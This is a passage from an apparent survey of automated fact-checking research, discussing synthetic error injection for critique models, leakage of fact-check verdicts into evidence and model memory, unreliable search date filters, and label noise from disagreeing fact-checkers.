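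They also show what several of these methods did to a news story about a fire engine that sank into a sinkhole. One program made four replacements in a summary. Changing "morning" to "night" created an error, but the other three changes did not. For instance, the program replaced "flooding call" with "emergency call", which was equally true.

The records labelled correct can also be mislabelled, because the evidence may not support the original explanation. That support is doubtful for the COVID-19 replies, which crowdworkers wrote about many different rumours, while the evidence is always the same web page. If a reply contains a figure that isn't on the page, the critique model still learns to label the reply correct.

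### Errors that no template describes

A draft could say that the MP deliberately inflated the homelessness figures, even though the evidence contains nothing about her intentions. The draft would be on topic and might get every number and name right, so all three critique models would probably approve it.

Mistakes of this kind are common in real model output. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-examined RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. The new review added 3,540 passages that the original annotations had missed:

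| Type of error | Share of newly marked passages |
|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% |
| Inconsistent numbers or logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Interference from the model's prior knowledge | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

In one case, a source said that a fraternity suing over an article would need to establish damages, but the model wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". At most a quarter of these errors, the ones involving numbers or logic, resemble a number swap. But the original annotators missed all of these errors, so the errors are probably subtler than average. Simple wrong numbers may therefore be more common in model output as a whole.

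MisMitiFact's swaps also use only material from the evidence. The number and name models therefore learn to spot a real number or name in the wrong place, but they aren't trained to spot one that the drafting model made up.

### FactCC and the gap between inserted and real errors

The idea of training on inserted errors comes from work on summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a model that judges whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the source article. Labelling enough summaries by hand would have cost too much, so they generated the training data as follows:

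1. Pick a random sentence from a news article and label it consistent.
2. Translate it into another language and back, which rewords it, and label the new version consistent too.
3. Alter these sentences by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". Label the results inconsistent.
4. Randomly repeat or delete some words, so that the model gets used to clumsy text.

This produced just over a million examples from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Kryściński and colleagues then tested FactCC on 503 sentences that summarisation models had written and people had labelled. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences, was 74.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A similar model trained on human-labelled claims about Wikipedia scored only 52.1 per cent, so training on artificial errors in news text was much more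 useful than training on human labels for a different task.

A second version of FactCC also highlighted the words it classified as wrong, an early step towards a critique. With these highlights, crowdworkers checked a sentence in 178 seconds on average instead of 225, and agreed with one another more often. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people spot easily but Kryściński and colleagues found hard to turn into rules.

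#### Accuracy on real errors

A model can be very good at finding inserted errors but worse at finding real ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained several checking models on FactCC-style swaps, and all scored above 90 per cent on unseen swaps. The table shows their balanced accuracy on errors from real summarisation models, for two kinds of news summary.

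| Training data | CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries | BBC one-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC-style swaps | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Low-ranked machine paraphrases | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
| 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries | 55.9% (best model) | 65.6–78.7% |

On the BBC summaries, models trained on tens of thousands of artificial errors did little better than guessing, while the best model trained on 2,000 human-labelled examples reached 78.7 per cent. This is probably because the artificial errors were of a different type from the real ones. In the BBC summaries that Goyal and Durrett examined, 60 per cent of the errors added information that wasn't in the article. Mixing up names from the article doesn't create errors of that kind, and neither do MisMitiFact's swaps.

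Models trained on the human-labelled BBC summaries also transferred poorly, reaching only 55.9 per cent on the other set. It matters most that the training errors resemble those the model will encounter, and human labels help mainly because they mark real errors.

#### Better labels and more realistic text

Gekhman and colleagues found a cheaper way to get real errors. They had summarisation models of various sizes summarise news articles, then used a much larger model to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with the article. Human reviewers checked 100 examples and judged 89 of the labels correct.

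To compare this method with earlier ones, they trained the same 11-billion-parameter model separately on 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The scores below are ROC-AUC percentages, which give the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen consistent summary above a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

| Training data | Summaries of similar articles | Summaries of BBC articles |
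|---|---|---|
| General reasoning data only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC's swaps | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| Real summaries labelled by a large model | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Falsesum, which uses a language model to alter human-written summaries, did best on familiar articles but fell far behind on BBC articles. The real summaries gave good results on both.

Gekhman and colleagues then separated the effects of better labels and more realistic text. A model trained on Falsesum plus general reasoning data scored 80.8 on average over the full benchmark. Relabelling the Falsesum examples with the large model raised this to 85.3. Replacing them with real summaries, and flipping enough labels to match Falsesum's rate of labelling errors, gave 85.5. Real summaries with the better labels gave 86.4. So correct labels and realistic errors were about equally valuable. This suggests that a strong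 model could improve MisMitiFact's data just by checking whether each swap had created an error.

#### Correcting as well as detecting

An incorrect critique that supplies a correction can do more damage than a wrong label. If the number model mistakenly marks 7,636 as wrong and gives 122,494 as the correction, the large model may well add the wrong number to a reply that was correct.

*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) reports that its correction model often rewrote summaries that were already correct, and recommends filtering these out first. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) had corrupted only 30 per cent of its training summaries as a precaution, to match the error rate in real ones. MisMitiFact can create up to 20 corrupted versions of an explanation, and the paper doesn't mention balancing them against the correct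 records. An imbalance could make its critique models flag errors that aren't there.

Inserted errors have also worked poorly for teaching models to correct themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, put artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at handling their own errors than the inserted ones, even when the inserted errors covered the same types. Sometimes a model identified its mistake and then repeated it. MisMitiFact avoids part of this problem because a separate model supplies the correction, but its training errors also differ from real ones.

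### Newer models trained on inserted errors

The most encouraging recent result comes from scientific peer review. *HalluPeer* (2026) used a language model to insert errors from a list of error types into reviews of conference papers. A detector trained only on these reviews found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews from another conference. But it had a false-positive rate of 22.1 per cent, which would mean about 250 false alarms if each genuine error was in a different review. That may be acceptable when a person checks every warning, but it would be a serious problem in a system like MisMitiFact, where a model acts on each critique automatically.

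The study also tested the detectors on errors that two other language models had inserted, and performance hardly changed, so the detectors had learned more than the patterns in one model's errors. Errors written by a language model can be much more varied than swaps, which may be why these detectors transferred better than the summary checkers did.

The models in *HAD* (2025) are closer to MisMitiFact because they name the type of error, locate it and correct it. They learn 11 types of error from mostly synthetic data across several writing tasks. According to the paper, such data can't capture the full variety of natural errors. The models also handle only one faulty passage per text, while real output often has several.

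Neither of these projects uses fact-check articles. MisMitiFact seems to be the only critique model from 2025 or 2026 trained on explanations from such articles, so nobody seems to have tried the obvious improvements yet. One would be to have language models write explanations of fact-checked claims and ask a stronger model to criticise them, using the journalist's explanation as a reference. The critiques would then address errors that models actually make, and still nobody would have to write them by hand.

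If good models made too few errors, researchers could withhold some of the evidence. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a dataset that does this to provoke unsupported answers, and classify the resulting errors as "semi-natural". They warn that such data contain too many errors caused by missing context. A critique model trained on them might become good at spotting invented facts but remain poor at spotting misread ones, so it would make sense to keep some number swaps in the training data.

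## Evidence that gives the verdict away

A verifier can learn to weigh evidence only if the evidence doesn't already contain the verdict. If it does, the verifier can score well by recognising the fact-checker's finding, but it may then fail on claims that nobody has checked.

Take the invented claim about Northfield's ten new libraries. The verdict can reach a verifier by three routes:

- A search for the claim returns the fact-check itself.
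- The search returns another page that repeats the finding, such as a local news story about the misleading boast.
- The verifier is built on a language model whose pretraining text included the fact-check, so it may remember the verdict and need no evidence.

Using a published fact-check is sensible when an old claim resurfaces. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave language models summaries of PolitiFact articles with the verdicts attached. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 90 per cent, while standard models given only the claim and who made it scored between about 10 and 30 per cent. Supplying the summaries is a good way to recognise claims that PolitiFact has already rated, but it doesn't measure whether a model can check a new claim.

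### Predicting the verdict without the claim

In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) tested whether verification models need the claim to predict its verdict. They trained models on the claim, the search snippets or both, using 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC, which pairs verdicts with search results. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for the language model BERT.

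| Input | PolitiFact | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| Evidence only | 35.9 | 32.1 |
| Claim and evidence | 29.2 | 31.3 |

BERT did best on PolitiFact when given the evidence without the claim. With two simpler kinds of model, adding the claim to the evidence changed macro-F1 by less than one point.

Hansen and colleagues use the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" to illustrate the problem. A search could return the same pages for both, in which case a model that ignored the claim would have to give both the same verdict. The researchers had already removed results from the site that supplied each claim, so BERT wasn't simply relying on the original fact-check. They concluded that the search results reflected whether the claim was true, but they didn't identify how.

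### How much of the evidence leaks

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined 16,244 MultiFC claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. A program flagged a search snippet as leaked if it came from one of 19 fact-checking sites or contained a telltale word such as "hoax", "myth" or "fact-check".

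The program found leaked evidence for 69.7 per cent of the claims. Web addresses alone identified leaks for 55.6 per cent, so for about one claim in seven the program detected the leak only from the wording. One such snippet, from Pinterest, revealed the verdict by beginning a sentence about the singer Merle Haggard's estate with "Fake news reports that".

Glockner and colleagues then checked the program by hand. They found leaked evidence in 97 of 100 claims it had flagged and in 32 of 100 it had passed. If those samples are typical, about 77 per cent of the misinformation claims had leaked evidence.

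The remaining evidence was rarely useful. Of the 68 claims without leaks in the second sample, only five had any evidence against them, so a verifier that ignored leaks would usually have had no evidence to refute them.

#### What BERT learned from the leaks

Glockner and colleagues tested whether models exploited the leaks by training BERT on the PolitiFact and Snopes claims that Hansen and colleagues had used. They included the titles of the search results as well as the text. The table shows macro-F1 on PolitiFact, with the test claims split by whether the program had found leaked evidence.

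| Input | Leaked (2,111 claims) | Not leaked (606 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 59.7 | 22.1 |
| Claim and evidence | 59.7 | 25.6 |

When the evidence gave away the verdict, adding the claim to the input did not improve performance. BERT scored only slightly above chance on evidence without such leaks, where random guessing among six labels would score about 17.

Claims with leaked evidence might simply be easier, so the team also tested BERT on 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both kinds of evidence, using one kind at a time. Macro-F1 was 58.5 with only the leaked snippets and 25.9 with only the clean ones, which is lower than the 29.5 scored by a model trained on the claims alone. BERT had trained on evidence full of leaks and could do well there without learning to use anything else, so its low score doesn't show that clean evidence is useless.

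#### Why the Snopes scores look different

On Snopes, the evidence-only model had a slightly lower macro-F1 on claims with leaked evidence (28.7) than on the rest (30.2).

| Label | Leaked | Not leaked |
|---|---|---|
| True | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| Mostly true | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixture | 18.0 | 28.6 |
| Mostly false | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| False | 85.8 | 73.2 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 28.7 | 30.2 |

Most Snopes claims in the data are false, including 73 per cent of those with leaked evidence and 56 per cent of the others. BERT therefore learned to associate signs of a fact-check with false claims. This helped it on false claims but hurt it on true and mixed ones, and macro-F1 gives each of the five labels equal weight. Micro-F1, which gives each *claim* equal weight, was 67.6 with leaks and 53.7 without them.

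So BERT relied on leaked evidence for both sites. PolitiFact's six labels are much more evenly spread, and the leaked evidence helped BERT recognise all of them.

### Why clean evidence is so scarce

Removing the leaks may not be enough. Glockner and colleagues argue that, for most misinformation, other pages don't contain the facts needed to refute the claim. They read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 claims that a text-based system couldn't handle, such as those about manipulated photographs. They then identified the main way the journalists had refuted each of the other 75.

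| How the journalists refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Traced the claimant's source or reasoning and showed that it didn't support the claim | 35 |
| Traced the claim to a source that wasn't credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 |

Journalists refuted about two thirds of the claims (49) by tracing the source and only about a quarter (20) with evidence that directly contradicts the claim. These shares are rough because the sample is small and covers two American sites, but the gap between them is large.

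One claim was that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was actually about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the reader knows that both describe the same event, and nothing in the claim's text shows that. Another claim was that COVID-19 vaccines will kill half a million sharks. No official document states that they won't, and fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding the false assumption behind it about squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

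A model that sees only the claim's text would therefore have to search for gas protests to find the report that refutes the claim, but there is no reason to run that search unless one already suspects that the claim misdescribes such a protest. The fact-check connects the claim to the report, which is why leaked evidence helps so much and why so little evidence remains without it.

If a training record contains the claim, unrelated reports about Dutch protests and the label "false", the sensible answer from the evidence is "not enough information". Training penalises that answer and rewards "false", so the verifier learns to call claims false even when the evidence doesn't refute them.

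The documents that fact-checkers cite don't fully solve the problem either. Glockner and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, UKP-Snopes, in which annotators compared each claim with snippets from the journalists' sources. In 45.5 per cent of cases the snippet neither supported nor opposed the claim. Most of the rest supported it, even though most of the claims were false. Journalists often cite a document because it shows where the claim came from, and a verifier that receives the document without that context can easily mistake it for support.

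The argument is strongest against models that get one sentence and a fixed set of pages. A record that includes the original post, as VeriTaS records do, gives a model something to trace. A model that can run its own searches could look for the post's source. Ordinary evidence can also help. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to label AVeriTeC claims as supported or refuted. The model was right 75.3 per cent of the time with no evidence and 78.2 per cent with evidence that they could date to before the claim, although they found no such evidence for more than half of the claims.

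### Verdicts that models remember

Filtering the evidence doesn't help if the model has already learned the answer. Rothermel and colleagues tested this with 2,500 VeriTaS claims, 100 from each quarter between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. Their models scored each claim from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact) without web search. The error was the squared difference from the benchmark's score, so for a claim the benchmark scored −1, answering 0 gives an error of 1 and answering 1 gives an error of 4.

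On average, the error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims published before a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, to above 0.8 for later claims. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. VeriTaS has more videos in recent quarters, which could have made the later claims harder, but the error also rose for text-only claims.

This is good evidence that old claims make models look better than they are, but weaker evidence that models have memorized *verdicts*. Training data that runs to 2025 includes fact-checks from 2024, but it also includes ordinary news from 2024, which a fact-checker could have used too. The cutoff test measures the combined effect of legitimate background knowledge, such as when a law passed, and leaks, such as how PolitiFact rated a claim about the law.

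Other cutoff tests give mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on RealFactBench fell from 70.07 per cent on claims from before 2024 to 48.74 per cent on the newest ones. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) reports no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on PolitiFact claims. But a steady score doesn't rule out memory. *Test of Time* (2025) shows that rephrasing test questions with a language model can remove a drop after the cutoff, even when the answers stay the same. The VeriTaS result is more convincing because the error rose even though language models had rewritten all the claims.

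#### New claims about old facts

A recent claim isn't necessarily new to the model. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025. They asked each of six models to fact-check each claim from memory, then used another model to extract the evidence from that fact-check and from the journalist's article. A program matched the two lists of evidence and flagged the claim if they were similar enough on three measures.

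The program flagged between 17.09 and 29.30 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. The team then gave the models web search and compared their verdicts on flagged and unflagged claims. All six models did better on the flagged claims, and the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for four of them. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap in macro-F1, at 11.34 points.

He, Cheng and colleagues call the flagged claims potentially contaminated, but their examples suggest that many are just easy. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can refute this from his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30. The journalist used the same two facts, and there was no earlier verdict for the model to have memorized. Still, the results show that a benchmark of recent claims can overstate how well a model finds new information.

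Memorization also affects how models search. On flagged claims, the two models whose accuracy differed most between the groups made significantly fewer searches that moved to a different aspect of the topic, probably because memorized information already indicated what to look for. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) reports a similar effect for a technique in which a model writes a hypothetical answer and uses it as a search query. The technique helped consistently only when the hypothetical answer contained statements that the reference evidence supported. A verifier can therefore appear to search well on old claims when it is partly relying on memory.

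#### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tried to measure memory more directly by replacing names and dates in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders. When they hid the names in "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", Qwen3-14B went from complete confidence that the claim was true to complete confidence that it was false. Across all claims, the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42.1 to 13.1 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 per cent, because most of the claims were false and the model had become more likely to answer "false".

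Nobody could verify the vaccine claim without knowing which country it meant, so some drop was inevitable. To allow for this, the team ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. It recognised more true claims with the names hidden. But GPT-2-XL is a poor comparison because, even with the names visible, it was right only 60.6 per cent of the time, less often than a model that always answered "false" would be. The test shows that Qwen3-14B depends heavily on what it knows about the people and places in a claim but, like the cutoff tests, can't distinguish memory of the verdicts from memory of the news.

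### Limiting evidence by date

A date limit removes pages published after the claim. VeriTaS requires one for every evaluation, and V and colleagues used Google's "before:" filter to collect evidence for QuanTemp++. In principle, a date limit excludes the claim's own fact-check and every page that repeats it.

Search engines' date filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran date-limited searches for 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For 71 per cent of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41 per cent it returned a page that directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81 and 55 per cent. The team read about 100 pages per question, so a verifier that read ten would find fewer leaks.

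They found four ways in which later information got through:

- Publishers update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 story had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates can be wrong. A page with a last-updated date in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Missing information can be a clue. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which suggested that none had happened.

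A newspaper may correct a story or link to a later fact-check beside it, and either could easily give the verdict away. About 46 per cent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27 per cent for 2025. PolitiFact's early claims may therefore be especially hard to protect from such leaks.

A stricter approach is to keep only pages with a reliable date from before the claim, but this discards a lot of good evidence. Lu and Setiawan found reliable dates for only 40 per cent of the evidence in AVeriTeC. When they excluded everything they couldn't date to before the claim, 54 per cent of claims had no evidence left.

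That makes the effect of leakage hard to measure. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 6.3 points higher with all the evidence than with only the strictly dated evidence. Among claims that still had some dated evidence, the gap was only 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as the most that hindsight could have helped. On QuanTemp++ there was almost no gap, which suggests that V and colleagues' filter had worked. But Lu and Setiawan took most of those dates from web addresses and search snippets, so they would have missed content added later to old pages.

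El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of the web instead, though they didn't test this. Frozen copies would deal with updated pages and sidebars, but they depend on having the right date for the claim, and that date was wrong for some of the reviews the VeriTaS team collected.

### Blocking sites and classifying pages

A date limit can still let through an older fact-check of the same claim, so researchers also block fact-checking sites, as the QuanTemp++ and OpenFC teams did. For OpenFC, Wang and colleagues also blocked web addresses containing patterns such as "/fact-check", which blocks a newspaper's fact-checks but keeps the rest of its site available.

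These lists work well against pages from known fact-checkers but miss other pages that repeat a fact-checker's finding. Even a complete list of fact-checking sites would not have removed the Pinterest snippet in MultiFC. Lists also miss new fact-checking sites and fact-checks that newspapers publish under ordinary addresses. A specialised search engine may not help either. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the risk depends mainly on how much the searchable documents overlap with the benchmark's sources.

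A classifier that reads the page could catch leaks from unlisted sites. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) built CREDULE, a dataset of 91,632 articles in three classes of similar size: credible, unreliable and fact-checked. They trained a classifier, EVVER-Net, to distinguish the classes so that a verifier would receive only credible articles. The table shows EVVER-Net's best accuracy.

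| Input | Text only | Text and the site's credibility ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Full articles | 89.0% | 94.4% |

The ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers. Adding them raises the classifier's score on titles by 12 points, so much of its success there comes from knowing about the publisher, which is close to what a blocklist already provides.

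The class labels are a bigger limitation. CREDULE's fact-checked examples come from datasets built on fact-checking sites, and its credible examples come from news outlets. A news story that reports a fact-checker's finding would therefore probably count as credible, and the classifier would learn to let through the same kind of page that a blocklist misses.

EVVER-Net is more useful for auditing datasets. Using text alone, it classified 35.3 per cent of the web evidence in one image-and-caption dataset, VERITE, as fact-checked, and 14.1 per cent in another, NewsCLIPpings+. It also revealed a different leak in FACTIFY, where the documents that refute claims come from fact-checking sites and the others from news outlets. EVVER-Net classified 95 per cent of the refuting documents as fact-checks, but only 6.4 per cent of the others. A verifier could do well on FACTIFY by recognising the style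 of a fact-check without comparing the document with the claim.

Filtering also leaves a verifier with less evidence. EVVER-Net would have discarded about 12 per cent of FACTIFY's news articles as leaked or unreliable. Chrysidis and colleagues didn't test how filtering changes a verifier's accuracy, but they expect accuracy to fall if the verifier had relied on leaks.

None of these filters affects what a model remembers. Researchers can test on claims from after a model's training cutoff, but those claims won't work for newer models that have trained on them. Lu and Setiawan tried to remove the memory from a small classifier built on Qwen3-14B. When they reduced the classifier's internal summary of each claim from eight numbers to two, the summary revealed much less about how events had turned out, and macro-F1 fell by three points. Some of that information always remained, because knowing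 what happened overlaps with knowing whether the claim is true.

### Does leakage harm a critique model?

Leaked evidence should do much less damage to a critique model that only compares a text with the evidence it receives. For example, Xu and colleagues' correct and corrupted explanations for the claim about rough sleepers differ only in the figure (7,636 or 122,494), and both records have the same claim and evidence. If the evidence includes "we rate this claim false", that line appears in both records, so the model can't use it to tell which sentence is wrong and has to compare the figures.

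The form of the evidence could still make the task too easy. PUBHEALTH's evidence text may contain the journalist's explanation almost word for word, because both come from the same article. A critique model trained on it could learn to find the matching sentence and look for the figure that differs. For a new claim, the evidence might be a census table with no matching sentence, and the model would have to work out which row the reply refers to. Training on the sources the journalists cited would be harder but closer to checking new claims.

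A critique model that has memorized the figure 7,636 could also produce the right correction without reading the evidence, and might later wrongly change a reply that accurately reports newer figures. A simple test would be to change the number in the evidence and see whether the critique uses the new number or the memorized one. T5-large, the model that Xu and colleagues trained, is small and has probably memorized few such figures, but a larger model would memorize more.

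Leakage matters more when the critique has to judge whether a reply refutes the claim. That judgment requires evidence that can refute the claim, and for most of the 75 claims Glockner and colleagues studied, such evidence was useful only to someone who had traced the claim's source. If the evidence is a fact-check, a journalist has already traced the source, and the large model mainly has to restate the finding. MisMitiFact's scores on PUBHEALTH are therefore a reasonable guide to how it would answer false claims that keep circulating after a fact-check, but they probably overstate how well it would answer new ones.

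## Errors in the labels and training methods that tolerate them

Even when the evidence is clean, a wrong label teaches a verifier the wrong answer. Labels from fact-check articles can be wrong for three main reasons:

- Fact-checkers disagree with one another, or rate claims that nobody can check.
- Researchers merge rating scales that don't match.
- A program links a text to an article about a different claim.

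Some training methods can tolerate these errors if they are random. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm because the verifier learns the pattern.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both. According to Altuncu and colleagues, the two sites overlapped on 77 of 1,503 fact-checks and agreed on 49 of those, or 64 per cent. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, far below the 0.82 that Wang reported after reading the PolitiFact journalists' arguments.

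PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of "half true" or "mostly false". The exact figures depend on how a researcher matches PolitiFact's six ratings to the *Post*'s Pinocchios.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison, between PolitiFact and Snopes, in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. A program scored pairs of claims by how many words they shared, giving rare words more weight, and counted pairs above a threshold as matches. They chose the method and threshold using statements that Lim had matched by hand. Of 11,639 Snopes claims published between January 2016 and August 2022, 749 had a match on PolitiFact.

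When Lee and colleagues treated "pants on fire" as "false", the sites gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 claims (69.6 per cent). The team read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a rating that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned" or "scam" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The two claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
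| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was over a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated a claim about the column "mostly true", while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and chose "mostly false".

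Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree closely. That is fair for people who read the articles but too generous for training data, because a record with only the claim and the rating loses the explanation. For example, both sites found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. A verifier trained on both records would get different labels for nearly the same sentence.

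Without the 98 differences in scale and the 57 mismatched claims, 594 claims remain, and the sites rated 73 of them (12 per cent) differently. The true rate of disagreement may be higher. Both sites rate most claims false, so some of the 521 matching ratings probably belong to mismatched claims too.

Other studies give very different figures for agreement. Altuncu and colleagues cite a study by Lelo in which five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks (68 per cent). Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023), in *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, looked at tweets that had received several replies linking to fact-checks. On average, 97.9 per cent of the linked verdicts agreed with the majority verdict for the tweet. But the team had dropped mixed ratings and merged the rest into "misleading" and "not misleading", which makes agreement look higher because most of the doubtful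 labels are in the middle of the scale. Several replies to one tweet may also have linked to the same article.

### Claims that nobody can check

Two newsrooms can also agree on a rating for a claim that has no factual answer. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 858 fact-checks from PolitiFact's national site, 66 from each year from 2007 to 2019. They judged the rated claim uncheckable in 92 of them (11 per cent), for example because it concerned the future, was too vague, or expressed an opinion or a personal experience.

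Mitt Romney predicted that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain, and PolitiFact rated this "mostly true" because experts thought it plausible. A verifier trained on this example learns to rate a prediction by what experts expected, which may differ from what happened. Vlachos and Riedel removed predictions from their early dataset, but a program that collects every rated claim will include them. It will also include claims for which there is no agreed measure, such as Donald Trump's statement that he had been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama had.

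The 11 per cent depends on Nieminen and Sankari's criteria, so it isn't an error rate. Sankari assessed the whole sample and Nieminen assessed a fifth of it. Their agreement on which claims were checkable was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. In one borderline case they describe, Trump said he had seen immigration officers liberate towns from a gang, and PolitiFact rated this "false" after finding no evidence of such operations. Nieminen and Sankari counted the claim as uncheckable because nobody can confirm what a person has seen, but "false" seems a reasonable training label for it.

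A more common problem, found in 279 fact-checks (33 per cent), was that a single rating covered several claims. The politician Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that other states were similar. PolitiFact rated the whole statement "mostly true". According to the figures in its article, the first part was true, but Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people and the country had 11.7. A program that split the statement into three claims and copied the rating to each would create at least two doubtful labels.

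Ratings can also vary within one newsroom. PolitiFact's "true" requires that nothing significant is missing, while "mostly true" allows a claim that needs clarification. Nieminen and Sankari point out that deciding what is significant takes subjective judgement. Poynter (2017) adds that editors may gradually change their standards. A verifier trained on ten years of ratings might therefore learn an average of several standards.

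### Merged rating scales

Merging ratings into fewer classes resolved few of the disagreements that Lee and colleagues found. When they combined "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true", agreement rose from 521 to 556 of the 749 claims. Many of the remaining differences involved ratings such as "miscaptioned", which don't belong on a scale from true to false.

Suppose a real photograph of a flood circulates with a caption that names the wrong city. If a lookup table converts the rating "miscaptioned" to "false", the label is right for a verifier that reads the caption, but it would teach a fake-image detector that a real photograph is fake. VeriTaS avoids this by scoring the image and the text separately.

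Dropping awkward ratings gives cleaner labels but changes the task. Pilarski and colleagues left out mixed ratings, which made up 10.5 per cent of the fact-checks in their replies. A verifier trained on the remaining fact-checks would have no examples of half-true claims, and would have to label any it was later given as either misleading or not misleading.

### How wrong labels change a score

Wrong labels in the test data make a good verifier look worse. Suppose there are two labels, "true" and "false", and each has the same chance e of being flipped, whatever the claim and whatever the verifier answers. A verifier with true accuracy a then gets a point in two cases: when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. Its measured accuracy is

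a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a true accuracy of a = 0.9 and a label error rate of e = 0.1, the measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A perfect verifier would score 0.90. Label errors also shrink the gap between two verifiers to 1 − 2e of its true size, so true accuracies of 90 and 85 per cent appear as 82 and 78 per cent.

If e is known, the formula can be reversed:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

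Here, (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives back 0.9. But the correction works only if the label errors are independent of the verifier's errors. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and a verifier also makes 10 mistakes. It scores 100 per cent if its mistakes fall on the 10 mislabelled claims, because it then agrees with every label, and 80 per cent if they all fall on other claims. A verifier that has learned the same errors from its training labels will be closer to the first case, so its score will be too high.

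Flipped labels do more damage when one class is rare. Take 90 false claims and 10 true ones, again with a tenth of the labels in each class flipped. Nine false claims and nine true claims are then labeled "true", so half of the "true" labels are wrong. Scored against these labels, a perfect verifier would still have an accuracy of 0.90, but its F1 for "true" would be only 0.64 and its macro-F1 0.79.

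### CrowdChecked: learning from unreliable links

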